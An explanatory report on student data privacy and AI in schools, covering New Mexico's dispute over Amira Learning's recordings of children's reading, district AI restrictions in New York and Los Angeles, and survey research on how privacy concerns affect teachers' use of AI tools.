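In late August, 35 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Padilla to complain that Amira had collected thousands of recordings without many parents knowing. They wanted the state to tell parents more and, except in unusual circumstances, require parental consent before anyone collected student data.

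The lawmakers also raised "model drift", by which they meant that the program might behave differently after training on children's voices. Suppose Rosa scores 2.1 in September and 2.4 in January, and the company updates its model in between. Her teacher would not know how much of the gain came from better reading and how much from the new model.

*Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reports that Amira Learning disputed the concerns about drift and student data. The company's yearly tests should catch a model that has become much worse for one group of children. But to compare Rosa's two scores, a district would also need to know whether and how much the model changed between them.

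The education department replied that Amira's assessment is not a chatbot or generative AI and does not make decisions about teaching. This is a reasonable description of the test, but it doesn't address the lawmakers' main objection, since a program can store a child's voice whether or not it uses generative AI. The reply also leaves out Amira's tutoring, which Albuquerque uses too.

The department gave districts more options for handling recordings. Districts can have them deleted daily, weekly or at the end of the school year, or choose not to save them. The department also invited companies to propose reading and math tests for future use, and said it would judge the proposals partly on student data privacy and security. New Mexico schools could therefore stop using Amira because of an ordinary purchasing decision.

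Amira Learning's New Mexico manual has a section on the consents that districts provide to the company, which fits the usual American practice of schools consenting on parents' behalf. Requiring each parent's permission would end the secrecy that the lawmakers objected to, but some parents never return forms, and their children may be among those who most need a reading test. A school could give those children the paper version, so the requirement would mostly add work for staff.

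In the fall, New Mexico proposed a rule on how schools and vendors collect, use and protect student data. According to *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* (Willis, 2026), the rule would permit some AI training, leave some other uses to contracts and not apply to existing contracts. The department also says that Amira's recordings are not biometric voiceprints. That is accurate, but someone who has a recording can make a voiceprint from it.

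As proposed, the rule would do little about the agreement that caused the dispute, but it would matter more for the next test the state buys. It also seems to fall well short of what the lawmakers wanted, because parents have no part in a contract between the vendor and the school authorities.

### Who worried about what

Privacy concerns came mainly from parents and superintendents. Sally DeRadke, whose child was about to enter second grade in Albuquerque, told Robbins that the program had collected her child's "biometric data" for a year without her knowledge. She still wanted her child assessed, but by a more traditional method.

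Stephanie Telles, an Albuquerque city councilor with a child in elementary school, warned that federal student-records law could let outside developers keep recordings to train commercial AI without parents' consent, and that this might get around local protections for immigrant families. She was partly right, since the law is much looser about a school's own vendor than about other companies that want recordings linked to students' names for their own use.

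The teachers' doubts mentioned in news reports were mainly about the scores of children with accents or speech disorders. Teachers can notice a scoring mistake by listening, but they have no way to see what happens to the recording afterward.

Concerns about data security and accuracy overlapped. Guy said that Los Alamos would wait until both were resolved, and the Albuquerque petition mentioned bias as well as biometric privacy. Wendy Graham, whose children first met Amira in a New Mexico summer program, used it at home with her daughter and came to doubt how well it understood her, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. Rebecca Betzen, an Albuquerque school board member, opposed Amira for a different reason. She thought schools should be working on teachers and students instead of computers.

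Amira Learning had already defended its scoring in *Delivering Equity*, dated May 2026, which reviews evidence that the company scores children with accents and dialects fairly, with particular attention to New Mexico. The evidence includes results for subgroups of students and scoring studies in individual districts, which the company describes as independent. Because the company gathered the evidence about its own product and has an interest in the result, it would help if the state checked a sample of New Mexico recordings itself. Deleting recordings within 48 hours makes this harder, because the state would need to save a sample, with parents' permission, before the company erased it.

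### Whether refusing Amira costs children early help

Casap, who spent 15 years as a Google executive promoting classroom technology, argues that the refusals will hurt the children they are meant to protect. He acknowledges that most education technology has not earned trust, but he thinks a screener that finds struggling readers at age five or six is worth defending. He cites research in which children who could not read at grade level by the end of third grade were four times as likely to drop out of high school.

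Casap's best evidence comes from the state education department's July report to lawmakers. Amira flagged 16.7% of New Mexico's first graders for signs of dyslexia in 2025–26, in line with national estimates. The previous computer-based screener had flagged 45%. Casap concludes that nearly half the state's six-year-olds had been wrongly labeled, often because their first language was not English.

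That is an overstatement, because some of the 45% presumably did have dyslexia, and a screener's flag is a reason to look more closely at a child, not a diagnosis. The lower figure suggests that the old test flagged too many children, but it doesn't show that Amira flags the right ones.

In a group of 100 first graders, 15 of whom have dyslexia, two screeners could both flag 17% of the children. One might find 12 of the 15 and raise five false alarms, while the other finds only seven, misses eight and raises ten false alarms. The rate also depends on the cutoff score the company chooses, and moving that cutoff can bring any test close to the national estimate. To tell a good screener from a poor one, the state would need specialists to evaluate some of the children Amira flagged and some it didn't.

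Albuquerque's reading results have a similar weakness. At the end of May, 34% of its first graders and 39% of its second graders were proficient, the highest figures since at least 2021. Deputy superintendent Randy Mahlerwein counts this as a success for Amira. But the scores came from Amira itself, in its first year as the state's required test, so part of the rise could be due to the change of test. Scores on a separate reading test would be better evidence.

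The state's waivers required districts that refused the program to use a different assessment, so schools can still identify children who need early help. Los Alamos chose DIBELS, which is designed to find young children who are falling behind. The refusals do take up more of teachers' time. If a one-to-one test takes ten minutes, a class of 25 needs more than four hours, and New Mexico tests three times a year. A small district can probably manage that more easily than Albuquerque. Casap's argument is therefore stronger when it is about quality and workload, and that version depends on whether a busy teacher would spot a struggling reader as reliably as the program does.

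Casap also fears that people will treat a reading screener like ChatGPT because both are called AI. The concern has some merit, but the New Mexico parents objected specifically to Amira recording their children.

### New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026, New York City, the country's largest school district, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly. It covers about 600,000 children, from two-year-olds in the city's 2-K program through eighth grade. Days later, Los Angeles, the second-largest district, removed generative AI from the district devices of all students, including high schoolers.

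Both restrictions depend on what the software does and who uses it. A policy written mainly to protect student data would probably also cover a reading tutor that stores a six-year-old's voice and a teacher who pastes a student's essay into a chatbot. Casap notes that the policies target generative tools such as chatbots and that the reading tutor Amira is not one. A ban on student-facing AI does not apply to the teacher's use of a chatbot. Data protection could be one motive for New York's cutoff at eighth grade, since federal law gives children under 13 the most protection online.

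Privacy therefore looks like a secondary reason in both cities, behind worries about how AI affects children's learning and development. In New York, Michael Mulgrew, the head of the city's teachers' union, supports the moratorium even though he has defended the privacy standard that his national union agreed on with Microsoft and later with Anthropic. If student data had been his main concern, an enforceable contract might have satisfied him.

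The restrictions still affect student data. Children who do not use a chatbot at school give the company that runs it no data during lessons, and younger children are less likely to have a phone to use it on instead. But many teenagers who find AI blocked at school switch to a personal device, where no school contract covers what they type.

In 2024, before the moratorium, a contract for an AI reading tutor met opposition in New York. The moratorium does not clearly settle that dispute, because a program that only scores children's reading may not count as generative AI.

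A pilot of a robot teacher in New York State is also on hold. If such a robot used a camera and microphone to follow a lesson, it could record children who never chose to speak to it, which is also a problem with lesson recorders.

### Google and the price of switching AI off

Los Angeles is also one of the districts in dispute with Google, which says schools will lose access to its search engine if they switch off its AI features.

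The terms make a policy like the one in Los Angeles difficult to carry out. A district can remove chatbots from its laptops, but if it also turns off Google's AI, its students lose the search engine that many of them use for schoolwork. The district could switch to another search engine, but that means changing settings on every device and retraining staff, which is a lot of work in the middle of a school year to avoid a feature it didn't request.

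New Mexico's districts had more leverage over Amira Learning than districts have over Google. A reading test is easy to replace, and Amira Learning stood to lose business in a state that required its product. Google is the leading supplier of education technology to American schools, so losing a few districts would hurt it much less. Even a very large district may need support from regulators or other districts to get Google to change its terms.

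### Comparing the responses

The table sets out what each response does about student data and what it leaves undone.

| Response | Example | Effect on student data | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the settings | Albuquerque, Las Cruces | The vendor deletes old recordings, and may make fewer new ones and keep them for less time | The vendor still records children; scores and models may outlast the audio |
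| Substitute another test | Los Alamos, with DIBELS | The vendor makes no new recordings | Teachers spend more time testing; the school still holds scores |
| Let families opt out | Albuquerque's opt-out form | Protects the children whose parents act | Parents must know what they are declining |
| Suspend the tool | Santa Fe, while it waited for guidance | Stops new recordings for a time | Old recordings stay unless the district has them deleted |
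| Ban a type of tool | New York City for one year, Los Angeles on district devices | Stops students' chats through the school | Students may use personal accounts; reading tutors may fall outside the ban |

A district worried mainly about voice recordings can set the tool to save no audio, which addresses that worry almost as well as switching to another test and costs far less. The district still has to trust the vendor to follow the setting. Teachers also lose the chance to replay a recording and correct a score, so the setting suits a district that trusts the program's accuracy. A district that doubts both the program's privacy and its accuracy, as Los Alamos did, has good reason to prefer a test given by a teacher.

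Opt-outs are the weakest protection on their own. They favor children whose parents follow school board meetings, and Albuquerque's form shows how easily a district can leave out the most important fact. They work better alongside another measure. For example, a district could save no audio for anyone and offer the paper test to families who still object.

Suspending or banning a tool does not delete the data the vendor already has. Santa Fe's pause stopped new recordings, but last year's would have stayed with the company until someone arranged to delete them. A district that stops using a reading tutor should therefore ask for a deletion certificate like Albuquerque's, and ask whether it also covers transcripts, measurements taken from the audio and any de-identified copies.

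## Whether privacy concerns change which tools are used

In New Mexico, worries about recordings of children helped persuade a few districts to drop a reading test. Elsewhere, most schools and teachers have kept using AI tools, though many say they worry about student data. A worried teacher may plan to use AI less but not do so, or may cut back without affecting what her district buys. Researchers know most about teachers' intentions, less about their behavior and least about how districts choose tools.

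### How researchers measure intention

Most studies of whether teachers will adopt a tool build on the technology acceptance model, which dates from the 1980s. In its basic form, the model predicts that people will intend to use a tool if they think it is useful and easy to use. Researchers ask teachers how much they agree with statements about a tool, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. They then use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each factor predicts intention while the others stay the same.

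Many researchers add further factors, such as confidence with technology or pressure from colleagues. With privacy concern added, the model is:

intention to use = (a × usefulness) + (b × ease of use) + (c × privacy concern) + everything else

The letters a, b and c are coefficients. Researchers usually standardize them by measuring every factor in standard deviations, so that readers can compare the factors directly. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.

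Suppose answers about usefulness, privacy and intention all have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Two teachers find a tool equally useful and easy to use, but one scores 0.9 points higher on privacy concern. If the privacy coefficient is −0.1, the model predicts that her intention to use the tool will be 0.09 points lower. If the teachers instead differed by 0.9 points only on usefulness, with a coefficient of 0.4, the predicted gap in intention would be 0.36 points.

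### Studies of teachers in China and the United States

Privacy concern has a weak link with intention in two studies of Chinese teachers, and a small American study detected no link.

Du, Chen and He (2026), in *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers*, surveyed 256 teachers who had already used generative AI in their work. The privacy questions covered student information, sensitive classroom data and unease about giving teaching materials to an AI system. In their model, privacy concern raises anxiety about AI (coefficient 0.21), and anxiety raises the intention to stop using generative AI (0.46). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.12 for not understanding how AI produces its answers and 0.16 for inaccurate output.

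An effect of 0.10 is small. If a teacher's privacy concern rose from the lowest possible score to the highest, her predicted intention to stop would increase by only about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

The simple correlation between privacy concern and the intention to stop using AI was 0.42, much stronger than the model's estimate of 0.10. Teachers who worried about privacy also tended to find AI inaccurate and hard to understand, and the model attributes part of the link to those worries. But it also assumes that privacy concern affects the intention to stop only through anxiety. This leaves out teachers who calmly decide not to put student records into a chatbot, so 0.10 may be too low.

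Du and colleagues also found three combinations of answers that went with a strong intention to stop using the tool. Privacy concern was central to one of them, alongside inaccurate output, anxiety and low satisfaction. This suggests that privacy may matter most to teachers who are already unhappy with the tool.

*Preschool Teachers' Intentions to Use GenAI* (Hao, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 399 preschool teachers in China, taken after a three-day workshop on generative AI. Perceived risk had a coefficient of −0.118 for intention to use generative AI, compared with 0.37 for the influence of colleagues and principals, 0.43 for usefulness and 0.495 for confidence with technology.

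Hao and colleagues' measure of risk combined data security with wrong content, so it does not isolate privacy. One teacher they interviewed raised both concerns, saying that uploading children's information to an outside platform "never feels completely secure" and that an AI story about animals might contain errors or frighten the children. Hao and colleagues call their results exploratory, partly because answers to different questions overlapped heavily. The participants had also chosen to attend an AI workshop, which teachers who avoid AI because of privacy would be less likely to do.

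*Adopting Generative AI in Future Classrooms* (Liu, Wang and Lei, 2025) surveyed 56 trainee teachers at a private university in the northeastern United States after they had tried Khanmigo for an hour and a half. Their intention to use such tools was significantly linked to perceived usefulness (coefficient 0.408) but not to perceived cyber risk, which includes data breaches and misuse of personal information.

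The study by Liu and colleagues is weak evidence that the trainees did not care about privacy. According to the researchers' simulations, a study of this size had a 43% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.25, so it would usually miss an effect as small as −0.118. The trainees were also trying out a tool made for schools, and most had no class of their own whose data they might enter.

| Study | Who took part | What the privacy measure covers | Link with intention | For comparison |
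|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 256 Chinese school teachers who had used generative AI | Student information, classroom data, teaching materials | 0.10 on the intention to stop | Inaccurate output: 0.16 |
| Hao and colleagues | 399 Chinese preschool teachers | Data security and wrong content together | −0.118 on the intention to use | Usefulness: 0.43 |
| Liu and colleagues | 56 US trainee teachers | Data breaches and misuse of personal information | Not significant | Usefulness: 0.408 |

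Researchers often combine even more worries in one measure. *Faculty adoption of AI-assisted teaching tools in Chinese higher education*, a study of lecturers at Shanghai University, describes perceived risk as covering academic integrity, loss of control over teaching, data privacy, bias and unreliable content. The coefficient for perceived risk could be large even if no lecturer worried about data privacy.

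All of these surveys also measured each teacher's concern and intention at the same time, so they cannot show that one caused the other or that teachers later did what they intended.

### Choosing between tools with different privacy terms

A teacher using a rating scale can mark privacy, accuracy and price as all very important. A discrete choice experiment instead asks people to choose repeatedly between imaginary products whose features vary, so they have to give something up. Researchers can then work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

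The closest experiment on AI in education is *Choosing the Future of Learning*, in which 1,705 people each made 12 choices between tools that differed in nine ways, including cost, accuracy, speed and ease of writing prompts. Accuracy and social expectations (whether other people think one should use the tool) influenced their choices most. Privacy was not one of the nine features, and the study was about users in general rather than teachers.

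There is no well-known experiment in which teachers choose between tools with different privacy terms, although one would be simple to design. Researchers could offer teachers a choice between a reading tutor that catches 90% of mistakes and keeps recordings until summer, and one that catches 85% and saves no audio. By varying the numbers, they could estimate how much accuracy teachers would give up for privacy. Some teachers might prefer stored audio because they can replay it and correct a wrong score.

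Other research on how teachers pick tools contains little about privacy. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) sorts teachers' criteria for judging AI tools into four groups: equitable, flexible, practical and rigorous. Privacy is not a separate group, though a teacher might count it under one of the four. According to Stanford HAI's *How Math Teachers Are Making Decisions About Using AI*, there is little research on how educators decide, and teachers in surveys point to competing priorities, training and their district's infrastructure.

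### Worried teachers still use AI

Most American teachers who worry about student data use AI anyway. In the Center for Democracy and Technology survey, Laird and colleagues found that 85% of teachers had used AI for school in 2024–25 and 54% worried about companies having access to students' data. Even if every teacher who did not use AI was worried, 39% of all teachers would have both worried and used it, so at least 72% of worried teachers used AI.

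Worry may still have an effect, since teachers who used AI only once in the year were counted as users. Some teachers may also have had little choice, because companies often add AI to products that schools already use.

The best international evidence comes from the OECD's 2024 Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). Fang and Jin (2026), in *Teachers’ AI Belief Profiles and Their Associations with AI Use*, analyzed answers from 40,680 lower-secondary teachers in 49 countries and regions. Teachers who saw more risk in AI were somewhat less likely to have used it in the previous 12 months (odds ratio 0.82).

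The odds are the chance that a teacher uses AI divided by the chance that she does not, so a teacher with a 50% chance has odds of 1. One more unit on the risk scale would multiply her odds by 0.82, lowering her chance to 45%. One more unit on the usefulness scale would instead multiply them by 2.74, raising her chance to 73%.

Only one of the five questions behind the risk score was about data protection. The others covered students passing off AI work as their own, unreliable information, bias and unsuitable teaching suggestions. Teachers who saw more risk used AI less in 40 of the 49 places and more in the other nine.

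Fang and Jin also sorted the teachers into four groups by their beliefs. The group that found AI most useful saw slightly more risk in it than any other group, yet 76.3% of its members had used AI, compared with 12.8% of the group that was largely indifferent. The groups differed far more in how useful they found AI than in how risky, so perceived usefulness probably explains most of the difference in use.

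Using AI may also make teachers worry more. Fang and Jin found that teachers with recent AI training were much more likely to be in the group that was enthusiastic about AI but also saw the most risk. In the American survey, the teachers who used AI least were also the least concerned about the data their school holds. Their doubts were more about teaching, and half of them said AI tools were more of a distraction from learning than a help, compared with 33% of the heaviest users.

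Privacy concerns have not stopped teachers' use of AI tools from rising. The share of US teachers using them at least a little went from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025, Education Week reports. These figures cannot show whether use would have grown faster without those concerns.

### Why some teachers do not use AI

On average across OECD countries, 75% of teachers who don't use AI said in the TALIS survey that they lacked the knowledge or skills, 48% thought AI should not be used in teaching and 12% said their school did not allow it. These figures come from *Using Artificial Intelligence* by Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions. About 33% of non-users felt overwhelmed by having to bring new technology into their teaching, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*.

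The list of reasons did not include privacy, so these figures don't measure how many teachers avoid AI because of privacy concerns. Some of the 48% may have been thinking of student data, and some schools may have banned AI to protect it. About four in ten of all teachers, including those who use AI, agreed that AI may compromise data privacy and security.

Among non-users who saw both the most usefulness and the most risk in AI, 58.9% blamed a lack of skills and 57.1% a lack of equipment or other resources. Only 21.8% said that AI did not belong in teaching, and more would probably have said so if risk were keeping them away. But a teacher whose only objection was about student data would have had to choose a reason that did not quite fit, or tick "other".

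Many teachers may have no firm view of the risks. Of the 40,680 teachers Fang and Jin studied, only 22,769 (56%) gave a usable answer to all ten questions about AI's benefits and risks. The researchers left out "I do not know" answers, but a teacher who does not know where a chatbot sends student data might avoid it for that reason.

Other explanations for the low use of AI in some countries mention privacy only indirectly, if at all. Euronews (2025) cites caution, unclear rules and limited infrastructure as likely factors. Martina Di Ridolfo of the European Trade Union Committee for Education listed training, workload, teacher shortages, motivation and curiosity. Caution and unclear rules could relate to student data, but they could just as easily relate to cheating.

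### Unapproved use and what teachers type

Privacy concerns could most affect which accounts teachers use and what they type into them, but researchers have measured neither well. There is no good national figure for the share of US teachers who use AI tools their school has not reviewed.

Gallup's figures allow a rough estimate of how many teachers use AI without formal guidance. Malek Ash and Senseman report that 18% of teachers have formal guidance on AI and cite earlier research in which six in ten used AI for work. Even if every teacher with guidance used AI, about 42% of all teachers would be using it without guidance. Some of them will be using a tool that their district bought and reviewed, so 42% is not an estimate of unapproved use.

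*Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students* explains that researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for a gap between the concern people express and the information they later disclose. The term would fit a teacher who worries about student data and still pastes a class list into her personal chatbot account, but not one whose worry leads her to type "a second grader who mixes up b and d" instead of the child's name. Both would appear in a survey as worried teachers who use AI.

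If worry makes teachers more careful without making them use AI less, worried teachers would probably avoid tasks that require student data. Teachers in general do use AI less for such tasks. Among the AI users Fang and Jin studied, 73.9% used it to work with teaching content and 72.6% to design lessons, but only 36.3% used it to analyze students' engagement and performance and 34.4% to support assessment. Fang and Jin point out that caution is only one possible reason, as teachers may also lack suitable tools or access to them.

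A comparison between two of their groups fits the idea better. Skeptical teachers saw more risk in AI than indifferent ones but were twice as likely to use it (25.9% against 12.8%). Among teachers who used AI, the skeptics were more likely to use it for planning lessons and less likely to use it for assessment, feedback and messages, or analyzing students' performance. This would make sense if they were keeping student data out of it. However, only about 300 of the indifferent teachers used AI, and the skeptics may have avoided these tasks because they distrusted AI's judgment.

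Teachers in the enthusiastic group saw the most risk, yet they were the most likely to use AI for all eight tasks in the survey, including those that involve student data. They may have removed names first or used a system their school had approved, but TALIS had no questions about either practice.

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether worried teachers switch tools. A teacher who moves from a personal ChatGPT account to her district's ChatGPT Edu account greatly improves her students' privacy, but TALIS would count her as an AI user both before and after the switch.

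Clear rules may make teachers more willing to use AI tools. In Gallup's *Teachers AI Report* (2025), teachers at schools with an AI policy were more likely to have used them. A policy might reassure teachers who were holding back, but a school might also write one because many of its teachers already use AI.

A district could test this with chat logs from its own approved tools. It could train a randomly chosen half of its teachers in handling student data, then use an automated filter to count how often names and diagnoses appeared in each half's messages, so that nobody had to read them. The district would not see what teachers typed into personal accounts, so a lower count among the trained teachers might mean only that some had switched to those accounts.

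### What the district decisions of 2026 can show

Santa Fe provides the strongest evidence that privacy concerns can change which tools a district uses, because its superintendent gave privacy as the reason for the change and named a replacement that did not record voices. Los Alamos gave both privacy and accuracy as reasons, so it is unclear whether privacy alone would have led it to stop using its tool. New York City and Los Angeles are weaker evidence because worries about learning seem to have mattered more there.

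About 90% of New Mexico's districts and charter schools had not chosen another test by September. This does not prove that they were unconcerned, because the state had allowed alternatives only in August, when schools were about to open and staff had little time to learn a new test. Albuquerque and Las Cruces kept Amira but had the vendor delete old recordings, a response to privacy concerns that would not show up in data on which products districts use.

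US schools have become more permissive about AI. Laird and colleagues found that the share of teachers who said their school generally allows AI in class rose from 31% in 2022–23 to 46% in 2024–25. Parents' opposition, which Prothero reported from the PDK poll, did not reverse that trend. In New Mexico, parents organized and went to board meetings, which may influence a district more than a national poll does.

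Several things besides privacy could explain why one district dropped a tool and another kept it:

- **Other worries.** Many of the parents who objected to recordings also doubted the scores of children with accents.
- **Timing.** New Mexico's waivers and Amira Learning's looser storage policy arrived on the same day. One made it easier to leave and the other gave districts a reason to stay.
- **The cost of switching.** A small district can give a one-to-one reading test more easily than a large one can.
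- **Organized parents and news coverage.** Both were strongest in a few places, which may also differ from the rest of the state in income and politics.
- **Opinions of the tool.** A district that already disliked the program may have found privacy an easier reason to give than poor results.

### How to separate privacy from the other reasons

A state could test whether privacy or accuracy was the main objection by changing only the privacy terms. It could randomly pick half of its districts and have the vendor save no audio there, while the other half kept recordings until summer. A year later, it would compare how many districts in each half renewed the program. If privacy was the main objection, renewals should be clearly higher where the vendor saved no audio. If accuracy was the main objection, saving no audio should make little difference, or might even reduce renewals by making scores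 harder to check.

Few states would run an experiment to test whether privacy concerns change which tools schools use, but the PowerSchool breach created similar conditions. It gave thousands of schools a new reason to worry about student data without changing how accurate any AI tutor was. Researchers could compare how tool use changed after the theft among districts whose data the hackers stole and among PowerSchool customers whose data they did not.

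In a hypothetical example, 20% of the districts in each group used an AI tool that stores student data before the breach. Two years later, the share was 30% among the affected districts and 36% among the others. Use grew by 10 percentage points in the affected districts and 16 in the others, so the estimated effect of the breach would be a reduction of six points. This method is called difference-in-differences.

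The estimate could be too high or too low. In Canada, many of the schools that lost data had left remote access switched on, so the affected districts may have been less careful about privacy to begin with and slower to react. The other districts read the same news and may also have become more cautious, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Researchers would also need reliable records of what each district uses. Illinois would be a good place to start, because its schools must publish a list of the vendors that receive student data. The lists would show when a district added or dropped a reading tutor, but researchers would have to ask the district whether it had only changed the tutor's settings.
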